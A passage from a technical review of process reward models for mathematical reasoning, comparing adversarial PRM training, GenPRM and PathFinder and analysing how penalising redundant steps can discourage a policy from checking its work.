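The second term penalises drift from the starting model and the third rewards varied output. Together they keep training stable. The generator and the PRM train in turns. Half of the reasoning steps used to train the PRM are correct, and the other half come from current and past versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect older kinds of error. In one example about rolling a die, the generator at first miscounts the odd faces and later takes a plain average of probabilities where the problem needs a weighted one.

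Juneja and colleagues used their PRM to guide four language models on five sets of mathematics problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best rival PRM, but a simple average of their published scores gives a gain of about 2.3. When used as the reward for reinforcement learning, their PRM raised Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on MATH500 from 76.8% to 86.8%. A reward based on final answers raised it to 80.0%, and the rival PRM raised it to 83.0%.

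These results don't separate error types, but the published failures suggest a familiar weakness in checking whether a theorem's conditions hold. The PRM accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate, and another that used Jensen's inequality outside the region where it holds. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator model is too small to write such errors.

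How they decide whether a generated step is wrong may matter more. A program compares the step with a reference solution on overall similarity, nouns and numbers, and the order of the operations. Deleting "provided that $x \geq 3$" barely changes any of these measures. If the program still classifies the altered step as correct, the generator loses a point for producing the kind of error the PRM needs to be trained on.

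One of the successes the paper highlights is also doubtful. The PRM flagged a solution with a correct final answer for cancelling a common factor in a fraction whose numerator and denominator both approach zero as $x \to 1$. If the problem was to find a limit, as the answer suggests, the cancellation is valid and the PRM was wrong to flag it.

### A rationale and a program before the verdict

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to write an analysis of each step, then a short Python program that checks the step. After the program runs, the model uses the output to generate a "yes" or "no" on whether the step is correct. The probability of "yes" is the step's score, and averaging this score over several independent attempts makes it more reliable.

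The training labels compare the chance of success before and after a step, both estimated by Monte Carlo. A step is positive if the chance after it is at least 80% of the chance before it. For example, a step that lowers the chance from 0.50 to 0.35 has a ratio of 0.70 and is negative, whereas an ordinary hard label would be positive. Zhao and colleagues kept a solution only if a language model prompted as a judge agreed with all of its labels, which removed about half of the solutions and left 23,000 examples.

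On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scores 75.2 with one attempt per step and 80.5 with eight. A version trained on the same data to give an immediate yes or no scores 60.0. Most of the improvement comes from the written analysis, which alone scores 79.3 with eight attempts. Adding code raises that score by about one point.

Zhao and colleagues report no PRMBench scores in their conference paper, so the effect on individual error types must be inferred. Code could expose some missing conditions. In the square-root example, substituting $x = -2$ into $(\sqrt{x-3})^2 = 5$ would show that the equation fails. Repeating a correct multiplication, however, passes any such check and leaves the chance of success unchanged, so the label is positive. There is little reason to expect GenPRM to detect redundancy unless it is instructed to check for it.

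PathFinder may also be less data-efficient than Pala and colleagues claim. They say it uses a third of the training data behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which they put at 1.5 million samples. But Zhao and colleagues' table of training data lists about 344,000 samples for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which would be fewer than PathFinder's 400,000.

### The price of penalising redundancy

The PRMs that best detect redundant steps also reject more steps in PRMBench's correct alternative solutions. The last column below gives approximate rejection rates, calculated from the published scores for those solutions.

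| PRM | Score on redundant steps | Rejected steps in correct alternative solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRM800K, neutral steps positive | 48.6 | 0.4% |
| PathFinder, PRM800K data only | 51.5 | 1.2% |
| The same data, reward alone | 58.9 | 4.3% |
| Trained on planning puzzles only | 59.1 | 26% |

Some of these rejections may be correct, since QwQ wrote the solutions and tends to write unnecessary steps. But QwQ also checks its work, and none of these training labels was designed to distinguish useful checks from redundant steps. PRM800K's neutral label applies to any correct step that makes no progress, whether it checks earlier work or only repeats it. In the planning puzzles, every move has a known effect, so there is nothing to check and backtracking only adds unnecessary steps.

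During reinforcement learning, even a small penalty on checks could stop a policy from checking its work. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, the policy makes a mistake in 10% of solutions, and a check finds and fixes 80% of those mistakes. Checking then adds 0.08 to the expected reward, so a penalty above 0.08 outweighs the benefit. If the policy improves until only 2% of its solutions contain a mistake, the benefit falls to 0.016. A penalty that was harmless early in training can therefore discourage checking later, including on harder problems where the policy still makes mistakes.

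Contrastive labels could avoid some of this. If the labelling model conditions on the earlier steps and its answer is still uncertain, a successful check should raise the probability of the right answer and receive a positive label. Repeating a calculation in which the model already has high confidence should receive almost no reward. Lee and colleagues did not test their PRMs in reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether such a reward would preserve useful checks. Until someone tests this, a developer who wants shorter solutions would do better to keep redundancy as a separate score with a small weight, and to measure during training how often the policy still catches its own mistakes.
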